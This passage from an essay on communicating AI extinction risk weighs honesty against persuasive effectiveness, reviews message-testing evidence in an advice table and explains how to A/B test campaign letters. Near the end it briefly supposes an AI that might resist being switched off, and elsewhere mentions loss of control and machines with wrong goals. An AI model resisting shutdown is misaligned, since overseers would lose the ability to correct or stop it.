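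Writers on superintelligence often use the same structure, contrasting a future in which humanity acts with one in which it does not. They should check that the hopeful future seems achievable as well as attractive. They should also be careful with studies that measure only feelings, because a campaign that tested these letters by asking about empathy would have judged them successful.

### Is raising concern a fair aim?

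Whether people understand a message may seem unimportant if it makes them more worried about a real danger. Anti-smoking posters frighten people without explaining how tumours form, and few voters know the details of the laws they support. If superintelligence could kill everyone, someone who backs a safety law for a muddled reason still helps protect others, and there may not be time to teach everybody the full argument.

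Others think raising concern is a fair aim only when the concern comes from understanding something true. A vivid story can raise concern about an imaginary danger as easily as about a real one, so higher concern doesn't show that an audience is better informed. Concern that rests on a mistake is also easy to undo. People who fear a conscious machine may stop worrying when they hear that AI isn't conscious, but hearing this would give people who fear a machine with the wrong goal no reason to stop.

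This second view is more persuasive for superintelligence than for smoking. Smokers who studied the medical evidence would almost certainly conclude that the poster was right. AI experts disagree about how likely extinction is, so a communicator can't assume that an audience that studied the evidence would reach the same conclusion. For the same reason, it would be unreasonable to require that people believe a particular probability. It is more practical to ask communicators to say only what they believe, give the actual reasons for the danger and admit that experts disagree. Those who try to calm the public should meet the same standard.

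Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people over jobs and children and use that pressure to win rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that politicians might respond with superficial measures such as age limits for chatbots. The approach is honest if campaigners care about jobs and children and say what else the rules are for. If they mention jobs only to get rules that reduce extinction risk, supporters who find out could reasonably feel deceived.

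Soares rejects the idea that communicators must choose between honesty and effectiveness. One reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that a plain statement respects listeners because it leaves them free to disagree, while phrases such as "we can all agree" pressure them. This is a good reason to speak plainly even if it persuades fewer people. But the low score for messages about extinction suggests that honesty and effectiveness sometimes conflict, and that people who consider extinction the main danger may get a weaker response if they say so.

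### Practical advice

| Advice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal and measure it directly, instead of assuming that concern will lead to action | Randomised experiment on climate letters; Jain's poll | Good, though the experiment was not about AI |
| Explain why a proposed remedy would work | Many health experiments; Roniger's study of AI articles | Fairly good for health, tentative for AI |
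| Choose words and pictures mainly for accuracy | Experiments on human-like wording and on pictures of AI | Good against large immediate effects, weak against small or gradual ones |
| Don't avoid extinction for fear of distracting readers from present harms | Three experiments with 10,800 people | Good for individual readers, weak for politics and news coverage |
| Use jobs and children to get attention, then check whether people act | Trippenbach and colleagues | Good evidence of which messages people prefer, none about action |
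| Back up claims about loss of control with a real incident | Engagious | Weak but promising |
| Name specific measures instead of asking for "more regulation" | Engagious, mainly from conservatives | Weak |
| Explain that AI could be dangerous without being conscious | Reactions in FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews | Untested, but it corrects a mistake that people make |

An organisation with a mailing list can run a better test than many of those in the table. It can send two versions of a message to randomly chosen halves of the list and count how many people in each half sign a petition. If 5 percent would sign after one version and 7 percent after the other, the organisation would need about 2,200 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A short follow-up question, such as why an AI might resist being switched off, would show whether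 the more successful version also left people better informed.
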